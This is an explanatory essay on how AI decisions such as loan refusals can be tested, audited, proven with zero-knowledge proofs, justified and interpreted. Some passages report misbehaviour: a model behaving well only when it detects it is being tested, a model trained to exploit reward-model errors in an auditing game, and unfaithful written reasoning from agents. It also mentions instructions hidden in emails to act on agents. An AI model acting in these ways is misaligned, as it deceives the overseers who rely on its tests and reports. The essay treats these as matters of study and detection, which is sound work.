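The basic test is to try a model on cases its developers did not use to build it. A lender with records of 10,000 past loans might build a model from 8,000 of them, then compare its predictions for the other 2,000 with what those borrowers did. These *held-out* cases expose a model that has merely memorised its examples. But they come from the same period as the rest, so good results may not last. If unemployment rises, a model that was right about 90% of held-out borrowers might be right about only 84% of next year's. So developers also need to test on later data and keep testing while the model is in use.

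Past records may still not show what will happen when people act on a model's predictions. The pneumonia model was right that patients with asthma died less often under the care they usually received. Supporters of testing reply that the hospital should then use the model only to predict deaths under usual care, because nobody had tested whether it could safely decide whom to send home. A trial could test that, but it might seriously harm patients with asthma before anyone noticed the problem, which doctors found without risk to anyone by reading the model.

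Trials are easier to justify when a mistake is less dangerous or someone can catch it. In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018), Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They enrolled 900 patients at primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of expert graders. The software detected the disease in about 87% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared about 91% of those who did not. To learn whether it also improves patients' health, researchers would have to compare patients screened by it with patients who get usual care.

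An audit for unequal error rates compares how often a system is wrong about different groups. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software. A lender can find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid by lending to a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores. It could lend to 1,000 people this way, then compare who repaid with what its scorecard would have decided.

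| | Long-term residents | Recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Repaid | 700 | 160 |
| Repaid, but the scorecard would have refused them | 35 | 16 |
| Defaulted | 100 | 40 |
| Defaulted, but the scorecard would have approved them | 45 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions, as a share of all decisions | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong refusals, as a share of those who repaid | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong refusals, as a share of all refusals | 39% | 31% |

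The scorecard is equally accurate for both groups, but it would refuse twice as large a share of the immigrants who repaid as of the long-term residents who repaid. No explanation of a single refusal could show this. However, long-term residents fare worse on the measure in the last row, because a larger share of their refusals were mistakes. An auditor has to decide which measure matters, since this cannot be determined from the data.

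Auditors can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible applications. If a form has 20 questions with ten possible answers each, there are 10²⁰ ways to fill it in. And a company may behave differently when it knows someone is testing it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A lender could show auditors one model and use another for real applicants.

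### Proving which rule a lender applied

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to catch such a lender without making it publish its model. The lender first makes a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before taking any applications, it runs its scoring program and a secret key through a mathematical function and publishes the short string of characters that results. Nobody can work out the program from the string, but the lender can later open the envelope by revealing the program and the key. It has no practical way to find a different program that produces the same string.

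When the lender refuses the applicant, it makes two more commitments, one to the data it used about her and one to the result. It then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the program it committed to earlier, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result. She can check the proof on her own computer without seeing the program. If the lender also gives her the key that opens the commitment to her data, she can see whether the data includes a missed payment.

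To make such a proof, the lender's software turns every step of the calculation into an equation. A checker could verify each equation, but a large model may have billions. In one common method, the checker instead sends the software random numbers, and the software's answers must stay consistent from round to round. Each round halves the problem, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms. If the claimed total is false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.

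This lets the applicant check the process without relying on the lender's honesty. If the scorecard approved her but a loan officer turned her down, the lender could not produce a valid proof of the refusal. If a neural network turned her down and the scorecard would have done the same, the lender could still produce a valid proof, but she would at least know that the rule the lender had committed to also led to a refusal.

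Such proofs would have helped CK, the Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract. If the company had committed to one formula and proved that each customer's score came from it, she could have told whether the formula was genuine without seeing other people's finances.

A proof does not show that a rule is fair or accurate, or that the data are true. Kroll and colleagues point out that a lender could also prove some facts about the rule itself, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if she were a man. To examine the rest of the rule, a court could order the lender to open the envelope.

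### What these proofs cost in 2026

Zero-knowledge proofs are already practical for the simple models that many lenders use. *ZK-SR117* (2026) uses them to establish the gap between two groups' approval rates in 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022, without revealing the applications. Each of the 32 proofs took less than four seconds to produce, and the resulting figure was within 0.0029 of the true one. A proof can confirm that a calculation was done correctly even when the data is bad, and the researchers found during this work that a placeholder code in the data had distorted the fairness figure.

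*FairZK* (2025) proposes two steps for models that a company wants to keep secret. The company first proves that the model meets a fairness standard. Each customer can then check that the same model made the decision about her. The paper concentrates on the first step.

Proofs are much harder to produce for large language models, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system took 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens, or word fragments, which the model had generated in less than a tenth of a second. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a proving time of nearly 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes only milliseconds to a few seconds.

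The cost of proofs may be falling quickly. The fastest system that Xia and colleagues list, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second on a single chip for a model with 31 billion parameters. They caution that the speeds in their survey are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware and level of security. If customers can get that speed in practice, cost would no longer be a good reason to refuse proofs for models of that size. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product, and judged that the largest models still needed more research.

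Some methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a seven-billion-parameter model, which took 388.3 seconds, with a method that checks the values along a path through the network. The second method took milliseconds, but its proofs were about 19 times as large.

Another option is a chip with a sealed area that signs a statement identifying the program it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends this for public agencies in the near term. People have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also need someone independent to keep the list of approved programs, because an agency that keeps its own list could approve any program it wanted to run.

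### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case where people can verify a result without understanding how anyone found it. Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program such as Lean checks every step. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematicians could check the result without looking inside the models, as long as they trusted Lean and confirmed that the formal statement matched the conjecture.

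The same approach works for some properties of software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs show, for example, that test programs built from one library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. There are usually too many such inputs for testers to try each one.

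A lender could use such methods to prove that its scoring program never reads an applicant's postcode, or that a higher income never lowers a score. It could not prove that a rejected applicant would have defaulted, because no set of rules determines who repays. Proving that a decision is right requires an exact definition of a right answer, which some public decisions have. If the law pays a family a fixed amount per child, an official can verify the payment from the number of children, regardless of which system calculated it. For most loans, diagnoses and job applications, testers can only measure how often a system is right.

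### Records of what AI agents did

An AI *agent* carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or databases. A lender's agent might fetch an applicant's credit file, write to her employer, calculate a score, ask a loan officer for approval and send the refusal. Methods that estimate how much each input contributed to one prediction are poorly suited to agents, because a mistake may lie in any step.

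Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, consider this text an unreliable audit record, because experiments have found that it does not always match what produced the answer. They expect companies will more often comply with the law by reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool use, the approvals it obtained and the outcome.

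If the lender's agent fetched the file of another woman with the same name, its written reasoning might cite a missed payment and accurately reflect the file it had read. An investigator who read only the reasoning would probably find nothing wrong, but the log would show a request for the wrong date of birth. A log of inputs can also reveal instructions for the agent that an attacker hid in an email or a web page.

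An investigator cannot always tell from a log why an agent chose one step over another. If an entry records that an officer approved the refusal, that does not show he read the file. The log is also useless if the company can edit it, though publishing a cryptographic commitment to the log each day would make later changes detectable. Syed and colleagues note that these logs still have no standard format, so each company decides what its agents record.

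### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

A bank that tested its system well and logged every step would still have to tell a refused applicant something. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the bank owes her a justification of the decision rather than an account of the model. He wants the bank to set out the facts of her case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and to connect them in an argument that she and a supervisor can follow. He thinks technical explanations mostly serve developers. A list of mathematical weights lets a bank comply with the law on paper without giving the applicant anything she can use.

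Górski compares the bank to a court. Judges must give reasons based on law and evidence, but nobody expects them to describe what went on in their minds as they decided. They may also consult an expert. Polish courts are not bound by an expert's opinion, and even when they follow it, they cannot justify a judgment just by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should not be able to justify its decision just by citing the score. It would have to write something like "Our policy excludes anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and your file shows one in March." The applicant could then dispute the fact, the policy or its application to her.

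That would help her with the input check and give her something to argue about in the outcome check, but it would not give her a process check, because the bank could choose its grounds after the decision. Górski suggests that language models might eventually draft such justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support them. A model that has to justify a refusal is likely to produce some grounds for it, whether or not they influenced the decision.

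The comparison with judges is less reassuring for lending. A judge's private motives matter less because an appeal court can overturn a judgment that the written reasons do not support. A refused borrower often has no comparable appeal, and discrimination law may depend on the real reason for a refusal. American credit law therefore requires lenders to give the factors they actually used. A bank could meet both demands by committing in advance to the policy its refusal letters cite and proving that this policy produced the refusal.

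### What an error rate cannot tell one applicant

The main objection to relying on tests is that they measure how often a system is wrong, while a refused applicant wants to know whether it was wrong about her. The scorecard in the audit was right about 90% of applicants, but 51 of the 142 people it would have refused repaid, so more than a third of its refusals were mistakes. From the audit, she could learn that her refusal had roughly a one in three chance of being a mistake, but not whether it was one.

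Even that figure depends on which group she compares herself with. It is 31% if she counts herself as a recent immigrant, and it might be different again for people of her age or occupation. All of these figures could be correct.

Supporters of testing can point out that an explanation, like an error rate, would not tell a rejected loan applicant whether she would have repaid. For mistakes that come from events nobody could foresee, an error rate may be the best evidence anyone can have. But some mistakes, such as a false entry on her file, have a cause that she could find if the lender told her its reasons.

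Audits can help people who never complain. If an auditor finds that awarding points for time at an address leads the lender to refuse too many creditworthy immigrants, a regulator could make the lender rescore everyone it refused. An audit is much less likely to reveal an isolated mistake, because one wrong decision caused by a false entry changes the error rate in a sample of 1,000 applicants by only a tenth of a percentage point.

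## The view that verification requires looking inside the model

Testers can only measure a model's behavior on the cases they try, and a model may do well on all of them for a reason that fails elsewhere. In the pneumonia project, researchers discovered the misleading asthma pattern because a separate program had produced rules they could read. Nobody knows how to turn a large language model into a short list of rules. Some researchers therefore try to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its outputs, and they doubt that people can verify the most capable models without doing so.

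### How this research differs from a duty to explain

Lawmakers and interpretability researchers both talk about understanding AI systems, but they want different things.

| | Duty to explain | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Usually one decision, such as a refused loan | The mechanism that produces a model's outputs |
| Readers | The affected person, or staff who use the output | Engineers and researchers |
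| Success | The reader understands the reasons and can act on them | Researchers can predict the model's behaviour and change it |
| Typical product | A letter with the main reasons | A diagram of the model's internal features and their connections |

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read loan applications, and the model rejects a woman who has missed a payment. A letter that names the missed payment may satisfy the law even if nobody has looked inside the model. A researcher would want to find the part of the model that responds to missed payments, and would predict that weakening it turns refusals into approvals. If that prediction held, the research would succeed even if the applicant could not understand the resulting diagram.

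Some laws concern a model as a whole. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares several situations under European and German law. A company director who follows a model's advice and a person who is refused a loan both need an explanation of one decision. But a manufacturer that has to make a product safe, or faces a claim after the product injures someone, needs to know how the model behaves in general. Research on mechanisms is better suited to these questions of safety and liability than to explaining why someone was refused a loan.

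The law can demand a lot of an explanation. Under a 2011 judgment of Germany's Federal Supreme Court, company directors who rely on an outside expert must check that the advice is plausible. Some lawyers think a director could do this for an AI system by comparing its advice with market knowledge and experience. Fresz and colleagues disagree, because the director has to examine the advice itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions. A director could not do this properly with an explanation that misdescribes the model.

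They conclude that existing explanation methods do not fully meet the needs of any of these areas of law. The methods cannot guarantee that an explanation is correct, and they seldom indicate how much confidence it deserves. Directors could compare several methods, but all of them might be wrong in the same way, and there is no established procedure for resolving disagreements between them. Fresz and colleagues also reject the argument that software should face no higher standard than people. They think the law could reasonably require better explanations from software than from people if software can give them.

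### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten common post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on several properties, including whether a method identifies the inputs that influenced an output, whether it gives similar explanations for similar cases, and whether its explanations are short. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the first ratings, then changed all of them after reading the literature on each method. They then decided which properties each article of the act requires and averaged the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

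The table applies their formula for Article 86, the right to an explanation, to SHAP, LIME and Anchors. Anchors looks for a short rule such as "any missed payment in the past year".

| Method | Identifies the right inputs | Stable and hard to manipulate | Short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

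SHAP also ranked first for Article 11 (technical documentation), Article 13 (what providers tell deployers) and Article 14 (human oversight). The ranking of the methods did not change when the researchers varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 20%.

SHAP's explanations may not always be true, despite its perfect mark in the first column. The ratings only rank the ten methods against one another, and Fresz and colleagues name SHAP as a method whose explanations may not match the model. Sovrano and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove compliance. All ten methods can work without access to a model's internals, so the scores do not show whether looking inside would satisfy the act any better.

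Lawyers may be less impressed by the explanations than the scores suggest. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), nine legal experts answered questions about explanations of a credit decision, and the researchers interviewed six of them. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and the study could not establish that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Nine people are too few to represent the profession, but they knew far more about the law than most loan applicants do.

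*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) raises the more basic objection that law and machine learning involve different kinds of reasoning. A legal explanation assumes that a decision has an intelligible cause and a justification. Most machine-learning models only find statistical patterns, and the paper argues that describing a pattern more clearly does not make it a good reason. It concludes that explanations can help auditors but cannot by themselves make an organisation accountable.

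Looking inside a model could answer at most half of that objection. An experiment might show that signs of foreign nationality caused the lender's model to refuse an application. A court would still have to decide whether the lender may refuse people on that ground.

### The case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the best-known case for interpretability research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He points out that a food delivery app lets customers leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function, whereas nobody wrote the part of a language model that summarises a document. Developers choose the training data and method, but the mechanisms emerge during training, so developers cannot look up why a model produced one word rather than another.

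Looking inside matters less for a model with one narrow job, such as a credit model, which a lender can test on past loans that resemble future ones. People use a general-purpose model for tasks that no tester thought of, and its good behaviour in tests could have several causes. For example, a model that refuses to help with fraud in general and one that refuses only when a request contains the word "fraud" would give the same answers until someone made the request without using that word. Amodei notes that developers can currently discover such gaps only by trial and error.

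Deception is a harder problem because if a model has learned to behave well only when it is probably being tested, more tests of the same kind will not reveal it. Amodei compares relying on a model's outputs here to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is unreliable. Volkswagen's cars similarly passed emissions tests by detecting when they were being tested. An engineer who read the cars' software could have found the code responsible, and Amodei wants a similar way to inspect AI models, which he likens to an MRI scan.

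Others want to use the results outside the laboratory. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposes using evidence about a model's mechanisms to support audits, certification and insurance. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, suggests that this evidence could help auditors look for specific problems, such as deceptive behaviour.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the argument. He writes that Anthropic will try to gain a "unique advantage" from interpretability in industries where customers need explanations. He also cites mortgage lending as an area where the law keeps opaque models out because lenders must explain their decisions. That claim is harder to defend now, because the CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex credit models a month after he wrote it. American lenders must still give accurate reasons, but a finding about a model's mechanism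 would help only if they could translate it into reasons an applicant understands.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

A language model turns each word fragment into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and changes them step by step until it can predict the next fragment. Many of these numbers are the outputs of simple units called neurons. In image models, researchers found some neurons that each responded to one thing. A neuron that detected cars, for example, drew on others that detected wheels. But most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things, probably because of *superposition*, which means that the models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

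An invented model with two neurons and three concepts shows the difficulty.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 1 | 0 |
| Illness | 0 | 1 |
| Bankruptcy | 1 | 1 |

If both neurons read 1, the text may be about a bankruptcy, or it may be about a loan and an illness. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second neural network that researchers train to separate such mixtures. They record the model's activations on a large amount of text. The autoencoder converts each list of activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. Training adjusts it to minimise

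rebuilding error + λ × total strength of the active features,

where λ sets how strongly researchers penalise the use of many features. In the example, "bankruptcy" at strength 1 rebuilds both neurons perfectly with a total strength of 1. "Loan" and "illness" together rebuild them equally well, but with a total of 2, so the autoencoder would choose "bankruptcy". That is usually the better guess if few texts mention both loans and illness, but it would be wrong about a patient who borrowed money for an operation.

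The features come without names, so researchers or another AI model read the passages in which a feature is most active and label it. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

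Researchers can test a feature's label by changing the feature and observing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

### How circuit tracing links features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following the steps a model takes from a question to an answer. A list of features does not show those steps.

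They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate part of the model's calculation. A model works in layers, each passing its results to the next. Each feature in the transcoder reads the activations at one layer and can affect the results of that layer and all later ones. They then replace the model's own neurons with these features to get a "replacement model" that is easier to study.

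For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next fragment of text as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms to the replacement model to make up for its differences from the original. They also copy the original's *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. But nobody can interpret the corrections, and the method does not explain why the model attended to those words.

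The researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. If a "capital" feature contributes another 1, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.5. Even for a short prompt, the diagram can have millions of connections, so software removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other points, and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and researchers group related points by hand.

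### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one experiment they gave the model the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

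The diagram suggested that "Dallas" activated "Texas", and that "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". But the diagram described the replacement model, so the researchers tested each step by changing features in the original model.

| Change to the original model | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | The model answers "Austin" |
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
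| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most persuasive. The researchers found the California features by giving the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inserted those features while the model processed the Dallas sentence, it named California's capital. A model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" should not have done that. The researchers had also chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

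The two-step account is incomplete, because the researchers found that the model also used a shortcut. Some of the checks are weaker than they look, because the way the researchers make a change can guarantee part of its effect on other features. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

This is a process check that does not depend on the model's own account of its reasoning. But for many decisions about people, it is simpler to change an input, such as a postcode, and run the application again. Looking inside is more useful when the model reacts to something that is not on the form and so cannot be changed there. For example, it might infer from an applicant's writing that English is not her first language. A researcher who found the feature for that inference could suppress it and see whether the decision changed.

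### How much of a model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present only the successes, and even in those they think they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also found that the model sometimes planned a rhyme before it began the line. For example, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the model wrote a line ending in that word. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or their method had missed the planning.

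Other researchers can use the method on models whose weights are public. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt it, and that one software library supports versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same way, because Anthropic has not published that model's weights.

Even with full access to a model, two careful teams can disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other on how a neural network did the same task. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. The paper's list of problems in interpretability research is more credible because Lan and colleagues work in the field and want it to succeed.

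Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features if their training starts from different random numbers. Automated labelling can find apparently meaningful features even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If researchers switch off one part of a model and the answer stays the same, that part may still have been responsible for the original answer, because another part may have taken over. More fundamentally, some theoretical work suggests that several different mechanisms may fit the same behaviour equally well.

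To show how a small choice can mislead people, Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary study of a medical model that labels cases as urgent. In the study, researchers run the model on an urgent case and on an altered version that it no longer labels as urgent. They copy one component's activations from the first run into the second and check whether the model becomes more likely to answer "urgent". This technique is called *activation patching*. The result might look like this, with invented figures.

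| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 20% | 30% |
| Probability of "not urgent" | 40% | 60% |
| Probability of any other answer | 40% | 10% |

The component has not changed the model's choice between "urgent" and "not urgent", because "not urgent" is still twice as likely. It seems important because the probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but that happened only because the component made other answers less likely. In the imaginary study, auditors who compare the two labels directly find that several supposedly important components make almost no difference, and they reject the study's main claim, while a hospital manager who read only the headline result would not have noticed the problem.

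According to Syed and colleagues, current methods are also far from fully explaining how AI agents carry out long tasks. They think researchers are more likely to succeed in the near term by studying a few dangerous mechanisms, such as those that lead an agent to follow harmful instructions. In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, though he expected a dependable "MRI" to take five to ten years. The problems that Lan, Syed and their colleagues described in 2026 make the longer estimate look more realistic.

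### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from its work on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests and compared them with a much simpler tool, the *linear probe*. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives a warning if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

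The probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were not in their training data. Detectors that relied on a few sparse-autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those new kinds. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 it argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a practical safety problem, use the simplest method that works and measure progress on that problem. It no longer treated a complete account of a model's mechanisms as the main goal.

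These results weaken the claim that people must understand a model's mechanisms to monitor it. A bank could use a probe to detect attempted fraud without knowing how its model represents fraud. It would have to test the probe like any other detector, by counting its errors. Sparse autoencoders can still be useful because they may reveal a feature that nobody expected, while a probe can find only what somebody has decided to look for and can supply examples of.

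In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described an attempt to make the model itself easier to understand. They trained small language models in a way that set nearly all the connections to zero. The mechanisms they found for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. Like Rudin's approach, this changes the model instead of explaining it afterwards. But these models need far more computing power than ordinary ones for the same ability, so the method is not yet practical for the largest models.

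### Use before a model's release

Developers have begun using these methods to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes one of the first such uses. Researchers looked for features that had become stronger during training and found several that responded to fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some safety tests.

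This is good evidence for Amodei's main argument. The model's behaviour in those tests depended partly on whether it treated the situation as artificial, so its ordinary test results may have made it look safer than it was. But suppressing features can disturb a model in other ways, so the experiment does not give a reliable figure for how often it would misbehave in real use.

Amodei describes another experiment, in which Anthropic staff trained a model to have a hidden flaw and challenged other teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contained chocolate, even where it did not belong. Three of the four teams found the flaw, and some of them used interpretability tools. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams could also search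 the model's training data, so the result supports giving auditors more access in general but does not show how much interpretability contributed.

### Public money and legal requirements

Governments have so far done more to fund this research than to require it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the defence research agency. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million international fund for alignment research, including interpretability.

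Lan and colleagues point out that regulators tend to specify what people must be able to understand and leave the method open. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, but it doesn't require anyone to examine the model's features. The US Food and Drug Administration includes clear information for users in its principles for medical devices that use machine learning, but it has acknowledged that the devices it authorises often have limited explainability.

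Amodei opposes mandatory "brain scans" for now because nobody could say what such a law should require. He wants companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. This would let outsiders compare companies, but outsiders would have to trust each company's account of what it found. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post failed replications and criticisms, and gradually turn what they learn into standards for auditors. If researchers agreed on such standards, legislators would have something more definite to require.

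### What a regulator or an applicant could do with a finding

A regulator could already use interpretability to decide what to test. Suppose its experts find a feature in the lender's model that responds to signs that an applicant was born abroad, and suppressing that feature changes 40 of 1,000 refusals to approvals. The regulator could then take new applications, add or remove those signs, and compare the decisions. If the decisions changed in the same way, the regulator would have evidence that a court could follow without accepting any theory about features. The EU's AI Office, which can demand access to the systems of companies it supervises, could try this where it has the expertise.

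A company's claim that it has looked inside its model and found nothing wrong deserves much less weight. The lender might have searched for a feature about nationality and missed it, or the model might spread that information across hundreds of features. A regulator could test the search by secretly training a copy of the model to discriminate and asking the lender's team to find the problem, much as Anthropic did with its own teams. If the team found the problem, that would show they can detect that kind of flaw, though they could still miss others.

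The refused applicant can do almost nothing with these methods herself because she has no access to the model. Even if the lender ran circuit tracing for her, it would probably give no clear answer about her application. A clear answer might show that a recorded missed payment affected the model's output, but not whether she had actually missed the payment.

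## Whether explanations describe what the system did

An applicant who is refused a loan cannot inspect the lender's model, so she depends on the reasons in her letter. If nobody can understand how the model works, those reasons come from a separate program that estimates which inputs mattered. If the lender uses a language model, the model may write the reasons itself. Researchers have checked both kinds of explanation against what the systems do.

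### How LIME imitates a model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It rests on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. To explain a refusal, the software makes a few thousand altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then looks for a simple formula, such as a weight for income plus a weight for missed payments, that minimises

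error in imitating the model on the copies + complexity of the formula,

where errors on copies close to the original count for more. The weights in the formula become the explanation.

LIME can expose faults in a model. In one experiment, a model classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, measuring the model's accuracy on test data did not reveal the problem.

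If a model's output changes abruptly between similar applications, there may be no simple formula that fits it. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged this and suggested measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

### How SHAP shares out the credit

SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output and reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time. The change when an input is revealed is that input's contribution. Because the change can depend on which inputs came earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order:

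φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S are set to the applicant's values and the others vary. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

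Suppose a lender's model uses two yes/no inputs, high income and a clean payment record. Each is "yes" for half of all applicants, independently of the other. The model outputs 1 (approve) if both are "yes" and 0 (refuse) otherwise, so its average output is 1/4. It refuses an applicant who has a high income but has missed a payment.

| Order | Average output at each step | Income | Payment record |
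|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1/4, then 1/2, then 0 | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| Payment record first | 1/4, then 0, then 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Average of both orders | | +1/8 | −3/8 |

The contributions add up to her result: 1/4 + 1/8 − 3/8 = 0. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up an output has this property and two others. The other two are that a missing input has a contribution of zero, and that an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

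That proof does not determine whom the lender should compare her with. If it compares her only with other people who missed a payment, the average output is already 0, and both inputs get a contribution of 0. If it compares her only with people on high incomes, her payment record gets −1/2 and her income gets 0. The arithmetic is correct every time, but the first comparison gives the missed payment no role in the explanation.

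She could also easily misread the +1/8 for income as meaning that a lower income would have hurt her chances, but with a missed payment this model would have refused her at any income.

### How programs find counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions.

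Programs usually look for the smallest change that would alter the decision, so they need a way to compare changes. Whether earning $2,000 more is a smaller change than having one fewer missed payment depends on how the developer measures each. Most programs also stop at a reasonably small change without proving that no smaller one exists.

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

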